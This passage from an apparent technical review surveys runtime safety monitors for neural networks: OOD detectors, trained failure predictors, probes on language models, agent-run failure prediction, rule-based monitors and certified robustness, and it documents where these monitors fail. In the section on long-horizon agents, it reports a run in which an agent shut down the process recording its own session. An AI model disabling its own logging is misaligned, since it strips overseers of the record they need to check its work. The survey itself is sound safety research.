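The predictions were fairly accurate overall. O'Brien reports that the map gave the best prediction in 13 of 15 cases, but six of those 13 were animal cases that lacked the labelled conditions needed to run the earlier method based on operating conditions. The map predicted better in seven of the nine cases where both methods could run.

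### What unlabelled images cannot establish

These predictions assume that the failure rate in each leaf stays the same, which no number of unlabelled images can confirm. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined only if the known facts also determine how likely each label is for each new input. Those likelihoods would be enough to work out the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task.

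In an invented example, a pedestrian classifier has only two leaves. In testing, half of the images landed in each, and 90% of the images in leaf 1 and 30% of those in leaf 2 showed a pedestrian. The network answers "pedestrian" in leaf 1 and "no pedestrian" in leaf 2, so it is right 80% of the time. In a new city, 70% of the unlabelled images land in leaf 1. There are at least two possible explanations:

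- The mix of scenes has changed, but pedestrians are as common as before within each leaf. Accuracy rises to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%.
- Pedestrians have become more common but look the same as before. In testing, 75% of images with a pedestrian and 12.5% of the others landed in leaf 1. To put 70% of the new images there, 92% of them must show a pedestrian. Accuracy falls to 0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 87.5% = 76%.

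The unlabelled images look exactly the same under both explanations, so the embedding map would predict 84% either way. That prediction would be wrong if the second explanation were true. More images would give a better estimate of the 70%, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between the two.

The same problem affects scores for single images. If a safety function always gave correct failure probabilities, averaging them over the new images would give the failure rate. Nobody can guarantee a correct estimate of that rate without assumptions, so the same is true of the probabilities.

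Either explanation would make the estimate possible if engineers knew it was true. The first is covariate shift as Garg and colleagues define it, which also requires the new images to be of kinds that occurred in the original data. The second is label shift, in which only the frequencies of the classes change. Labelling a random sample of images from the new city would also help.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that relies on a different assumption. If the network is wrong on 10% of the original test images, they set a confidence threshold so that 10% of all the test images fall below it. They then predict that the error rate on new data will equal the share of new images below the same threshold.

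The best version of this method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts of the full ImageNet, such as a newly collected set of photographs, and by about 1.5 points on a 200-class version of ImageNet that also included drawings and other artwork. The method did worse when the images showed unfamiliar varieties of known classes. The average error rose from 4.2 points on familiar varieties to 11.4 on unfamiliar ones for 17 classes of living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 for 26 classes of objects. The other methods tested also got worse.

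### When detectors can learn what is unfamiliar

Like predicting failures, detecting OOD inputs is impossible in general, even though it may seem to require knowing only what familiar inputs look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm that receives only familiar data can approach the best possible detector as it gets more data. The algorithm has to succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, since nobody knows in advance which will occur.

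If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look identical, no algorithm can learn to tell them apart in general. Fang and colleagues proved that this can also be impossible when the two kinds of input never overlap. Suppose the training images show roads by day and by night, but none at dusk. Dusk might be a familiar condition that the sample happened to miss, or it might be unfamiliar. A larger sample would help with dusk, but it would still have other gaps. Fang and colleagues also found that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the distinction in the non-overlapping case only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

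Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the amount of data needed depend on the particular distribution. A lack of overlap still wasn't enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But they showed that any one of three additional assumptions makes learning possible under the relaxed definition:

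- There is a gap, so that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one.
- The probability density of the familiar inputs, or of the unfamiliar ones, changes smoothly.
- The familiar inputs have a probability density and fill a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

If there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. This detector is a nearest-neighbour monitor with k = 1, so the theory helps explain why such monitors can work.

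The assumptions are harder to check for a real network. Engineers don't know τ. With the gap or smoothness assumption, they can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance only if they also know a limit on the size of the familiar region. With the convexity assumption, even that limit isn't enough. The gap also has to exist in the space where the monitor measures distance. A classifier's embeddings may separate inputs well, but they may also place an unfamiliar object among familiar ones, and then no distance threshold can tell them apart.

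In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their earlier paper, Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theory is more encouraging for images whose content and style clearly differ from those of the training images. Detecting such images is useful, but an image of a pedestrian in slightly unusual lighting may be more dangerous.

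### Recent comparisons

Experiments also suggest that no embedding score is best for every network. In 2022, Sun and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and measured what share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted. Softmax confidence accepted 58% on average, the Mahalanobis distance 38% and the nearest-neighbour distance 29%. The Mahalanobis distance was also inconsistent, accepting 6% of the images in one set of scenes and 84% in another.

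*Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every embedding to length 1, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours. Without scaling, an embedding's length strongly affects its Mahalanobis distance, so unfamiliar images with short embeddings can look familiar. With scaling, the Mahalanobis distance beat the nearest-neighbour distance in every case considered, reversing the earlier ranking. The scaling also made the embeddings fit the Gaussian assumption better. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the same scaling and also uses how much an image's distances to the different classes vary.

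*CORE* (2026) reports that switching between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image recognition, changes the performance of embedding scores more than that of any other group of methods. The paper says this is likely because covariance estimates can break down in large embeddings, and because a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs look closer to the training data than they should.

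*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also found that the best detector depends on the network and its training. Scores based on the top class's lead over the others did better when the shift was small, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings did better as it grew. The paper shortlists detectors for a new network by measuring how tightly its embeddings cluster by class. This method needs no unfamiliar images, which helps because a team rarely has the right ones.

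Embedding distance can be worse than softmax confidence at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar inputs. In the single CIFAR-10 run in *ShiftGuard*, misclassified images were further on average from the centre of their predicted class, but distance had an AUROC of only 0.822 for detecting errors, against 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding distance to the confidence-based scores made them worse. Shin and Kim got small gains from adding a distance, but they had designed theirs to measure what confidence leaves out.

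Even a detector that reliably flags unfamiliar images may not help choose the right fallback. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on a CIFAR-10 network with different kinds of unfamiliar input, including adversarial attacks. The detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for the different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily. A car that should slow down in fog but ignore its camera during an attack would need more than one of these scores to choose between the two responses.

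## Training a second model to predict failures

The embedding map in O'Brien's thesis fits a small decision tree to the network's test results. The third way to build a safety function takes this further by training a larger second model, often another neural network, on such results. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the finished network on labelled inputs.
2. Mark each input 1 if the network failed on it and 0 if it succeeded.
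3. Train the second model to predict the mark from information that will be available in use, such as the image or the network's inner layers.

Unlike a familiarity score, a failure predictor can learn that snow is harmless to a particular detector but crowds are not. It needs examples of failures, though, and a good network supplies few. If a detector fails on one image in 1,000, then 64,000 labelled images contain only about 64 failures to learn from. (Forecasting very rare failures takes other methods.)

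### Comparing two descriptions of an image

Zimmermann and colleagues built a failure predictor for YOLOv8, a common object detector. They labelled photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, by whether the detector had missed anyone. Their method computes a safety score in five steps:

1. Run the detector and copy its features, the numbers in its inner layers, at three scales. These correspond to small, medium and large objects.
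2. Run the same image through DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images. This gives an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Pass the detector's features through attention layers, which combine lists of numbers and give more weight to the relevant ones. These layers first mix the three scales and then add information from the DINO embedding.
4. Use two small networks, called encoders, to compress the results into 64 numbers each: a list e for the detector and a list w for DINO.
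5. Take the cosine of the angle between the two lists as the safety score:

s(x) = (e · w) / (‖e‖ ‖w‖)

To train the attention layers and encoders, Zimmermann and colleagues converted the score s into an estimated probability of failure, (1 − s)/2. Training pushes this probability towards 1 on images where the detector missed someone and towards 0 where it found everyone. The detector and DINO stay fixed.

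The finished function accepts an image if s is at least 0.843, which means an angle of at most about 32 degrees. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the function would accept an image with the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose cosine is 0.96, and reject one with the lists (3, 4) and (1, 0), whose cosine is 0.6.

Zimmermann and colleagues interpret a wide angle as a mismatch between the detector's features and DINO's broader knowledge of images. But the angle is meaningful only after training has lined up the two lists on safe images, and it doesn't seem to be essential. When they replaced it with an ordinary small network that compares the two lists, the main result dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. A predictor trained on the same labels with only the DINO embedding did much worse, so the detector's own features evidently matter a lot. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report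 a trained predictor that uses only those features, so it is hard to tell how much DINO adds.

### What the function caught

The main measure is person recall, the share of people the detector finds. The detector's recall was 64.3% on 2,693 test photographs not used in training, and 84.5% on the photographs the safety function accepted.

Rejecting images at random would have left recall at about 64.3%. A nearest-neighbour monitor raised it only to 65.1%, and the DINO-only predictor raised it to 69.1%. The nearest-neighbour monitor had an AUROC of 0.543 for separating safe from unsafe images, compared with 0.929 for the full method. On familiar photographs, failure labels were therefore far more useful than a measure of how familiar each image was.

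The advantage was much smaller on COCO-O, a collection of images in six unfamiliar styles or conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold from the ordinary photographs, as a team without labels for the new images would have to. The table shows person recall on accepted images:

| Images | Accept everything | Nearest neighbours | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
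| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six COCO-O sets | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The trained predictor did worse than nearest neighbours on sketches and handmade objects. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that in such extreme styles, the network tends to fail on the images that are unfamiliar, which suits the familiarity methods. The predictor's average lead across the six sets was only 1.4 points, but its average AUROC on them was 0.803, against 0.689 for nearest neighbours. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the predictor probably ranked the images fairly well, but the threshold set on ordinary photographs didn't suit the new ones.

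### How many images it rejected

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the function rejects 5% of safe images, those on which the detector found everyone. This false positive rate doesn't include rejections of unsafe images, so the function could reject half of all images and still meet the 5% target.

They don't report the total share rejected, but the recall figures set a minimum. Let q be the share of people who appear in rejected images, and let r be the detector's recall on those images. Then:

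0.643 = 0.845 (1 − q) + r q

If the detector found nobody in the rejected images, q would be about 24%. This is the lowest possible value, and it would mean that some 2,600 of the 10,777 people in the test were in rejected images. The detector probably found some of them. With a recall of 40% on the rejected images, q would be 45%, and with a recall of 50% it would be 59%.

These are shares of people, not images, and the two may differ considerably. One missed person makes an image unsafe, so crowded images are more likely to be unsafe. If the detector had a 64.3% chance of finding each person, independently of the others, it would find everyone in only 11% of images with five people. The function may therefore have rejected many crowded images.

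Every test image also shows at least one person, so the test doesn't measure how often the function would raise a false alarm on empty roads, which a car's camera often records.

### Labels from the detector's own training images

The failure labels came from photographs in the part of COCO used to train the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues used 90% of these photographs to train the failure predictor and the other 10% to set its threshold.

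Training the predictor on the network's own training images can bias it, partly because the network usually makes fewer errors on those images than on new ones. If the network misses a person in 20% of its training images and 40% of new images (invented figures), a predictor trained on the training images will tend to give failure probabilities that are too low for new images.

The kinds of failure may also differ. After training, the detector may still miss people who are tiny or mostly hidden, but it has had a chance to learn the unusual poses and clothing in its training photographs. The labels would then contain few examples of people it misses because no one like them appeared in those photographs, and a safety function especially needs to catch these failures.

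The threshold has a similar problem. The detector's features may differ between images it was trained on and new ones, which could give safe training images higher scores than safe new images. A threshold that rejects 5% of the safe training images would then reject more than 5% of the safe new ones.

The rise in recall to 84.5% is still valid, because the test photographs were new to both models. The ranking evidently carried over to them well enough to be useful. The bias is more worrying for anyone using the estimated probability or relying on the 5% figure.

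The simplest remedy is to label images that the detector never trained on, as O'Brien did for the embedding map. If labelled images are scarce, engineers can divide them into five parts, train five detectors that each leave out one part, and use each detector to label the part it didn't train on. Those labels describe five slightly different detectors instead of the one in the car, but they include failures on new images.

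### Predicting the size of the loss

A failure predictor can also estimate how badly the network will do. *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) argues for predicting the network's loss, which measures its error on an input. The researchers found that the best threshold for detecting out-of-distribution inputs under one type or severity of shift didn't necessarily work for another, but the scores used with those thresholds often had a fairly strong relationship with the loss.

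They therefore fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the loss from such scores. They trained it on artificially altered images and tested it on real shifts. For a network that outlines polyps in medical images, the average prediction error was 5%, which corresponds to about 0.03 in intersection over union. If the network's outline really scored 0.80, a typical prediction would be 0.77 or 0.83.

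Altering images is an easy way to produce more failures, and it may also reduce the problem with training images, since the network hasn't learned the altered versions. This works only if the artificial changes affect the network much as real ones do.

A predicted loss allows a graded response. A clinic could accept outlines with a small predicted loss, send those with a moderate predicted loss to a nurse and discard the rest. It could later change these limits without retraining anything, whereas a yes-or-no predictor's labels fix the definition of failure.

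However, the loss may not measure what matters for safety. A detector that misses one of 30 people may have a lower average loss than one that finds everyone but draws imprecise boxes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore prefer to predict missed people directly. Loss prediction seems better suited to tasks such as outlining polyps, where quality varies by degrees.

### Assessors for language models

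The same procedure works for a language model. Engineers collect its answers to many questions, mark each one right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the marks. An assessor makes this prediction from the prompt, before the language model has answered:

a(x) ≈ P(v = 1 | x)

Here x is a description of the prompt, and v is 1 if the answer turns out to be correct.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard test for assessors in which they can't use the language model's answer. This avoids generating answers that will probably be wrong and prevents a persuasive but false answer from misleading the assessor.

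They tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions. For each model, they trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four ways of turning a question into numbers and three standard classifiers. Most of the 492 assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a model could answer if the assessor had to keep the model's accuracy above a fixed level. The best model answered about 75% of all questions correctly. Several pairs of model and assessor could keep accuracy at 80% while accepting a good share of the questions, but that share dropped sharply when the required accuracy was 90% or more. If a medical assistant had to be right 99% of the time, these assessors would reject nearly every question.

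The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks they hadn't trained on. The pairs that did best on these tasks differed from those that did best on MMLU-Pro, so a team can't safely choose an assessor by testing it only on the kind of questions it trained on.

These baselines were deliberately simple, and describing the question better may help. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and the amount of material to work through. A language model follows written instructions to rate each demand from 0 to 5 or more. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

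Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail on a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. In practice, a separately trained assessor learns how the demands combine. They applied this method to 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

Their assessors beat those that used text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. According to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) was better than a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters at ranking right answers above wrong ones on new tasks.

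This is similar to scoring a pedestrian detector by brightness and type of scene. A short list of meaningful conditions gives the second model fewer chances to learn accidental details of its training questions. But as with the detector, the list may leave out whatever causes the next failure.

### Probes that use a model's inner activity

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that makes predictions from the activity in another network's inner layers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activity of language models after they had processed a question but before they began to answer.

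For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics when the model reasoned briefly, compared with 0.68 for a simple classifier that used only the words in the question. When the model reasoned at length, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer, reached 0.76, so the information was still there in a more complicated form.

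This loss of accuracy makes sense, since the probe predicts the outcome before the reasoning begins. The more the model reasons afterwards, the more the outcome can depend on steps the probe had no access to.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning effort. On a set of competition problems, this method matched the accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost. When the score is low, the fallback is a more capable model. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on another subject.

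Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, tested this kind of transfer. They used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with nine collections of medical questions and five of reading-comprehension questions. Each probe used 2,560 numbers from one inner layer. The table shows its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers:

| Training and test questions | Medical | Reading comprehension |
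|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Different collections of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |

Some transfers were much worse than average. A probe trained on open-ended medical exam questions had an AUROC of 0.378 on questions patients had asked doctors online, so it tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. Transfers between medical questions and reading comprehension averaged 0.500 and 0.489, no better than chance.

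Training on several collections at once helped, as did using fewer numbers. With eight medical collections for training and the ninth for testing, the AUROC rose from 0.627 with all 2,560 numbers to 0.689 with 250 carefully chosen ones. Choosing 250 at random gave 0.677, so most of the gain came from reducing overfitting.

Jafar and colleagues found a likely reason for the poor transfer. Only 10.7% of the 250 chosen numbers were related to errors in the same direction in all eight training collections. For the rest, a high value went with wrong answers in some collections and right answers in others.

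The error rate also varied from 6.2% to 71.5% between medical collections, so a failure probability estimated on one collection could be far too high or too low for another. The labels were uncertain too, because another language model had graded the medical answers.

Probes for related tasks have had similar trouble. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones could fail when the statements were negated. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their AUROC values may not apply to those models. Still, a team would need direct evidence before assuming that a probe works on a new kind of task.

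### Hard tasks and failing runs

Many language models now work as agents, taking a long series of actions to complete a task. A safety function might try to stop an agent's run before it goes wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual test of such functions can be misleading.

In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure probability of 0.1, and every run of the second 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because all ten runs get the same score. The overall AUROC is high only because the predictor gives the harder task a higher failure probability.

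The same thing happened with 80,036 recorded runs of a coding agent. A predictor that used only the model's past failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the agent's first five turns had an AUROC of 0.686 over all runs, but only 0.543 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the AUROC for these same-task comparisons rose to 0.653. On another set of 67,074 runs, it stayed at about 0.5 throughout the first 20 turns.

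Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs with a fixed computing budget. Stopping runs early was worthwhile only if the AUROC within a task was at least about 0.84 to 0.93. Deciding which tasks to attempt was more useful.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the safety function is used to decide. A function that accepts or refuses a task before work starts must estimate how hard the task is, and 0.945 would be an excellent result for that purpose. But a function that interrupts a run needs evidence about that run. The distinction doesn't matter for a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

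Work on robots gives some evidence that probes can warn of failure during an individual run. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes probes that estimate a robot model's chance of failure from the most recent 40 steps of its internal activity. An alarm counts as useful only if it comes while the robot can still recover. During that period, a probe on the raw activity had an AUROC of 0.65, and one that first separated the activity into more interpretable features had 0.71, although the margins of error overlapped.

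Like O'Brien's robot arm, an agent can complete its task and still do harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in a collection of agent runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, the agent shut down the process that was recording its own session, and the task still counted as solved. An assessor trained on task scores would learn to treat that run as a success. Someone would have to label the unsafe actions to train it to predict harm.

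### When both models fail together

A neural network used to check another may fail on the same inputs. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian from one network also hides the pedestrian from the other.

A second model can have high overall accuracy and still miss every failure of the first. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of images and the second model gives a wrong verdict on 10%. If the errors are independent, the system accepts a bad detection on 1% of images. If they occur on exactly the same images, it accepts one on 10%, because the second model misses every failure while being right on the other 90% of images.

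Probes are especially prone to this problem because they depend on the same inner layers as the network's answer. If the detector's features contain no information about a pedestrian, a probe can't detect the pedestrian from them.

Predicting a failure can be easier than avoiding it. If a pedestrian detector often misses people in fog, a second model can predict a likely miss by recognizing that the image is foggy, without having to find the pedestrian itself. Similarly, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which small language models predicted the performance of larger ones on some tasks.

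Using a second model with different training data and a different architecture should also make shared failures less likely. DINO learned from unlabelled images, while the detector learned from images with boxes around people, and their architectures differ. However, Zimmermann and colleagues trained the layers that compare the two on the same COCO photographs as the detector. They also tried three other general vision models, and recall on ordinary photographs varied only from 84.4% to 85.1% across the four. These results don't measure how often the models fail together, but they give no sign that the choice of architecture makes much difference. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design an image to fool both the detector and DINO.

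Changing the information the second model receives may help more than changing its design. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied a driving model that describes its next manoeuvre in words and then plans a path. A second model judged whether the path matched the description. Following a bend in the road can look like changing lanes if the judging model is given only the path's coordinates. Adding the path's position relative to the lanes on a map raised the F1 score for all four judging models tested, from a range of 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, though false alarms were still common.

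Zimmermann and colleagues also reply that their safety function should raise an alarm by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles. Their cosine averages 0 and typically varies by about 0.125, so a cosine above 0.843 is extremely unlikely. If a strange image made the two encoders produce unrelated results, the function would therefore reject the image.

Strange images may not have this effect. The encoders don't produce random numbers, and the detector's list already contains information from DINO, so the two could stay aligned on an image that neither model handles well. The tattoo images suggest that this happens. In the tattoo images that the function accepted, the detector found only 11.9% of the people, so the function did not raise an alarm by default.

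A more modest approach is to expect shared failures and measure them. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a smaller version of the main model as the safety classifier, which makes shared failures quite likely. They therefore use separate data with safety labels to estimate how often an action is unsafe after each classifier verdict. If 30 of 1,000 chatbot replies classified as harmless are actually harmful, the system assigns that verdict a 3% risk. Because the same data also helps to train the classifier, they add a margin to avoid underestimating the risk.

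This estimate includes every shared failure in the labelled data, whatever its cause, but not those that arise only in new conditions. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers keep records after deployment, look for failures the monitor missed, and recalibrate it regularly.

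## Scoring by rules and proofs

The fourth way to build a safety function is to start from a written statement of what must not happen, so engineers can write a rule or prove a property before any failure has occurred. The safety score is then a margin, such as how far the system is from breaking the rule or how much an input could change before the property stopped holding.

### Rules checked while the system runs

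Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe FAME, a framework that turns written safety rules into small monitoring programs. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. One of the paper's examples is:

always: if distance < 30 m and the object is a pedestrian, then confidence > 0.8 at some point within 0.1 s

A rule like this also gives a score. For a pedestrian within 30 m, the score is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeds 0.8 during the 0.1 seconds. If the confidence goes from 0.60 to 0.75 to 0.86, the score is 0.06. A negative score means the detector has broken the rule.

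Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, an older relative of the detector Zimmermann and colleagues used. For any object within 30 m ahead that the detector classified as a pedestrian, the rule required its confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the hard scenarios, the detector failed to meet the requirement without giving any sign of trouble, which they call a silent failure. The monitor caught 29 of the 31. In one case, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames.

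In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects that the detector classified as pedestrians, so these errors didn't break it. Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. Checking that rule requires the true labels, which are available in a simulator but not to a car on the road.

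The monitor would probably also miss anyone the detector never finds. It flagged the pedestrian lost in the glare because the detector had found that person before the turn.

Yang and Wang identified the failures using the same requirement that the monitor checks, so the detection rate of 29 in 31 mostly shows that the monitor applies its rule correctly. It is little evidence of how much dangerous behaviour the rule covers. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

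A rule-based alarm has a practical advantage over a low score from a second network because engineers can find out which rule the detector broke, when, and by how much.

### The safe radius

Other properties concern what the network would do if the input were slightly different. The safe radius of an input is how far it can change in any direction before a stated risk appears. For a classifier, the risk is usually that the predicted class changes.

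The exact radius is very hard to compute, but a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound. This constant, L, is a cap on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the next-highest score. Then for any two inputs x and x′:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Suppose the margin is 2.4 and L is 8. The bound follows in three steps:

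1. Changing the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most 8r.
2. The margin therefore stays above zero as long as 8r < 2.4.
3. The predicted class can't change until r reaches 2.4 / 8 = 0.3.

The certified radius is m(x) / L, or 0.3 in this case. The real safe radius may be larger, but it can't be smaller.

The certified radius depends on which output the constant describes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, usually uses a constant for the whole list of class scores. One score can fall while another rises, so with straight-line distance the margin can change up to √2 times as fast as the list. If the 8 in the example were such a constant, the certified radius would be only 2.4 / (8√2), or about 0.21.

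A radius of 0.3 is also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.3 could mean that one value changes by 0.3, or that all of them change by about 0.005, which is hardly visible. Fog changes an image by far more, so the certificate doesn't apply to it.

### Several kinds of risk

Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same argument to other risks. They replace the margin with any function s(x) of the network's outputs that is negative when the risk is present. Let Q be the fastest rate at which s changes between x and any other point within some distance d of it. The certified radius is then s(x) / Q, provided that this is no larger than d. Here fₐ(x) is the softmax value of class a, and ε is a limit that the engineers choose:

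| Risk | s(x) |
|---|---|
| Class a no longer leads class b by enough | fₐ(x) − f_b(x) − ε |
| The network becomes unsure | D(x) − ε, where D(x) measures how far the softmax values are from all being equal |
| The probability of class a falls too low | fₐ(x) − ε |

The second risk is that a small change makes the network unsure about an image that is still clear to a person. Xu and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous in a shared-control car, because the system may hand control back in a situation that looks easy to the driver, who has stopped paying attention.

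To find Q, they run the network on many points near x and search for the one where s changes fastest. This doesn't require access to the network's weights. They used it on image classifiers with up to 101 layers, but in those tests they let only a 50 × 50 pixel square of the image change.

The formula is a theorem, but a radius calculated from a searched value of Q is only an estimate, because the search can miss the steepest point. If Q is really 8 but the search finds only 6, the calculated radius for a margin of 2.4 is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the guarantee is false. In tests on a handwritten-digit classifier, the search still gave a more accurate value of Q than even a million random samples did.

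Xu and colleagues also compared six digit classifiers. The most accurate, at 99.41%, had an average rate of change of about 77, while one with 97.95% accuracy had a rate of 32. Softmax values can't differ by more than 1, so these rates correspond to radii of at most about 0.013 and 0.031 when every pixel can change by that amount at once. Xu and colleagues recommend the less accurate network for safety-critical uses, which makes sense only if small disturbances are more dangerous there than ordinary errors.

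### Networks with a known constant

A reliable Lipschitz constant can come from the network's structure instead of a search. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

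The product is usually much larger than the network's true constant. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, so a margin of 2.4 would certify a radius of only 0.04. Many researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce large margins. According to Brau and colleagues, computing the certificate then takes one run of the network, which is fast enough for a safety function in a moving car.

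However, if L is the same for every image, the certified radius ranks images exactly as the margin between the top two scores does, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order. The radius therefore can't separate right predictions from wrong ones any better than the margin can. It is a kind of confidence score that also provides a guarantee about small changes to the image.

These networks have become much larger. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a design that scales to billions of parameters and keeps improving as it grows, whereas earlier designs stopped gaining much from extra size. The design doesn't use attention, the main component of language models, because attention multiplies parts of the input together, so its rate of change has no fixed limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

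### Statistical checks on single outputs

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, replace the worst possible change with a sample of random ones. Their setting is aviation, where safety engineers set a permissible probability of failure for each part of an aircraft. For the most serious failures, the guidance they cite allows no more than one in a billion flight hours. Since nobody can show this for a whole image classifier, DEM decides which individual outputs to trust:

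1. Run the network on the input.
2. Create 1,000 copies of the input with small random changes.
3. Count how many of the copies get the same class as the original.
4. Accept the output if the count is above a threshold. Otherwise, send it to a human expert.

An attacked image often lies in a small pocket of wrong answers, so random changes tend to move it out and change the class the network assigns. Katz and colleagues choose the size of the changes and the threshold separately for each class, using attacked and unaltered images.

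Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two CIFAR-10 networks. Depending on the class and the network, it caught between 86% and 99% of attacked images, while an earlier detector based on the activity of the network's neurons caught between 30% and 57%. But DEM accepted between 50% and 99% of genuine images. With one network, it accepted 99% of the frogs and 51% of the cats, so an expert would have to check about half of the genuine cats. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the overall results don't meet aerospace standards.

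They had also removed every image that the networks misclassified without an attack, which was 12% of the test images for one network and 16% for the other. DEM may well accept many such errors, because a network can misclassify both an image and all 1,000 of its altered copies.

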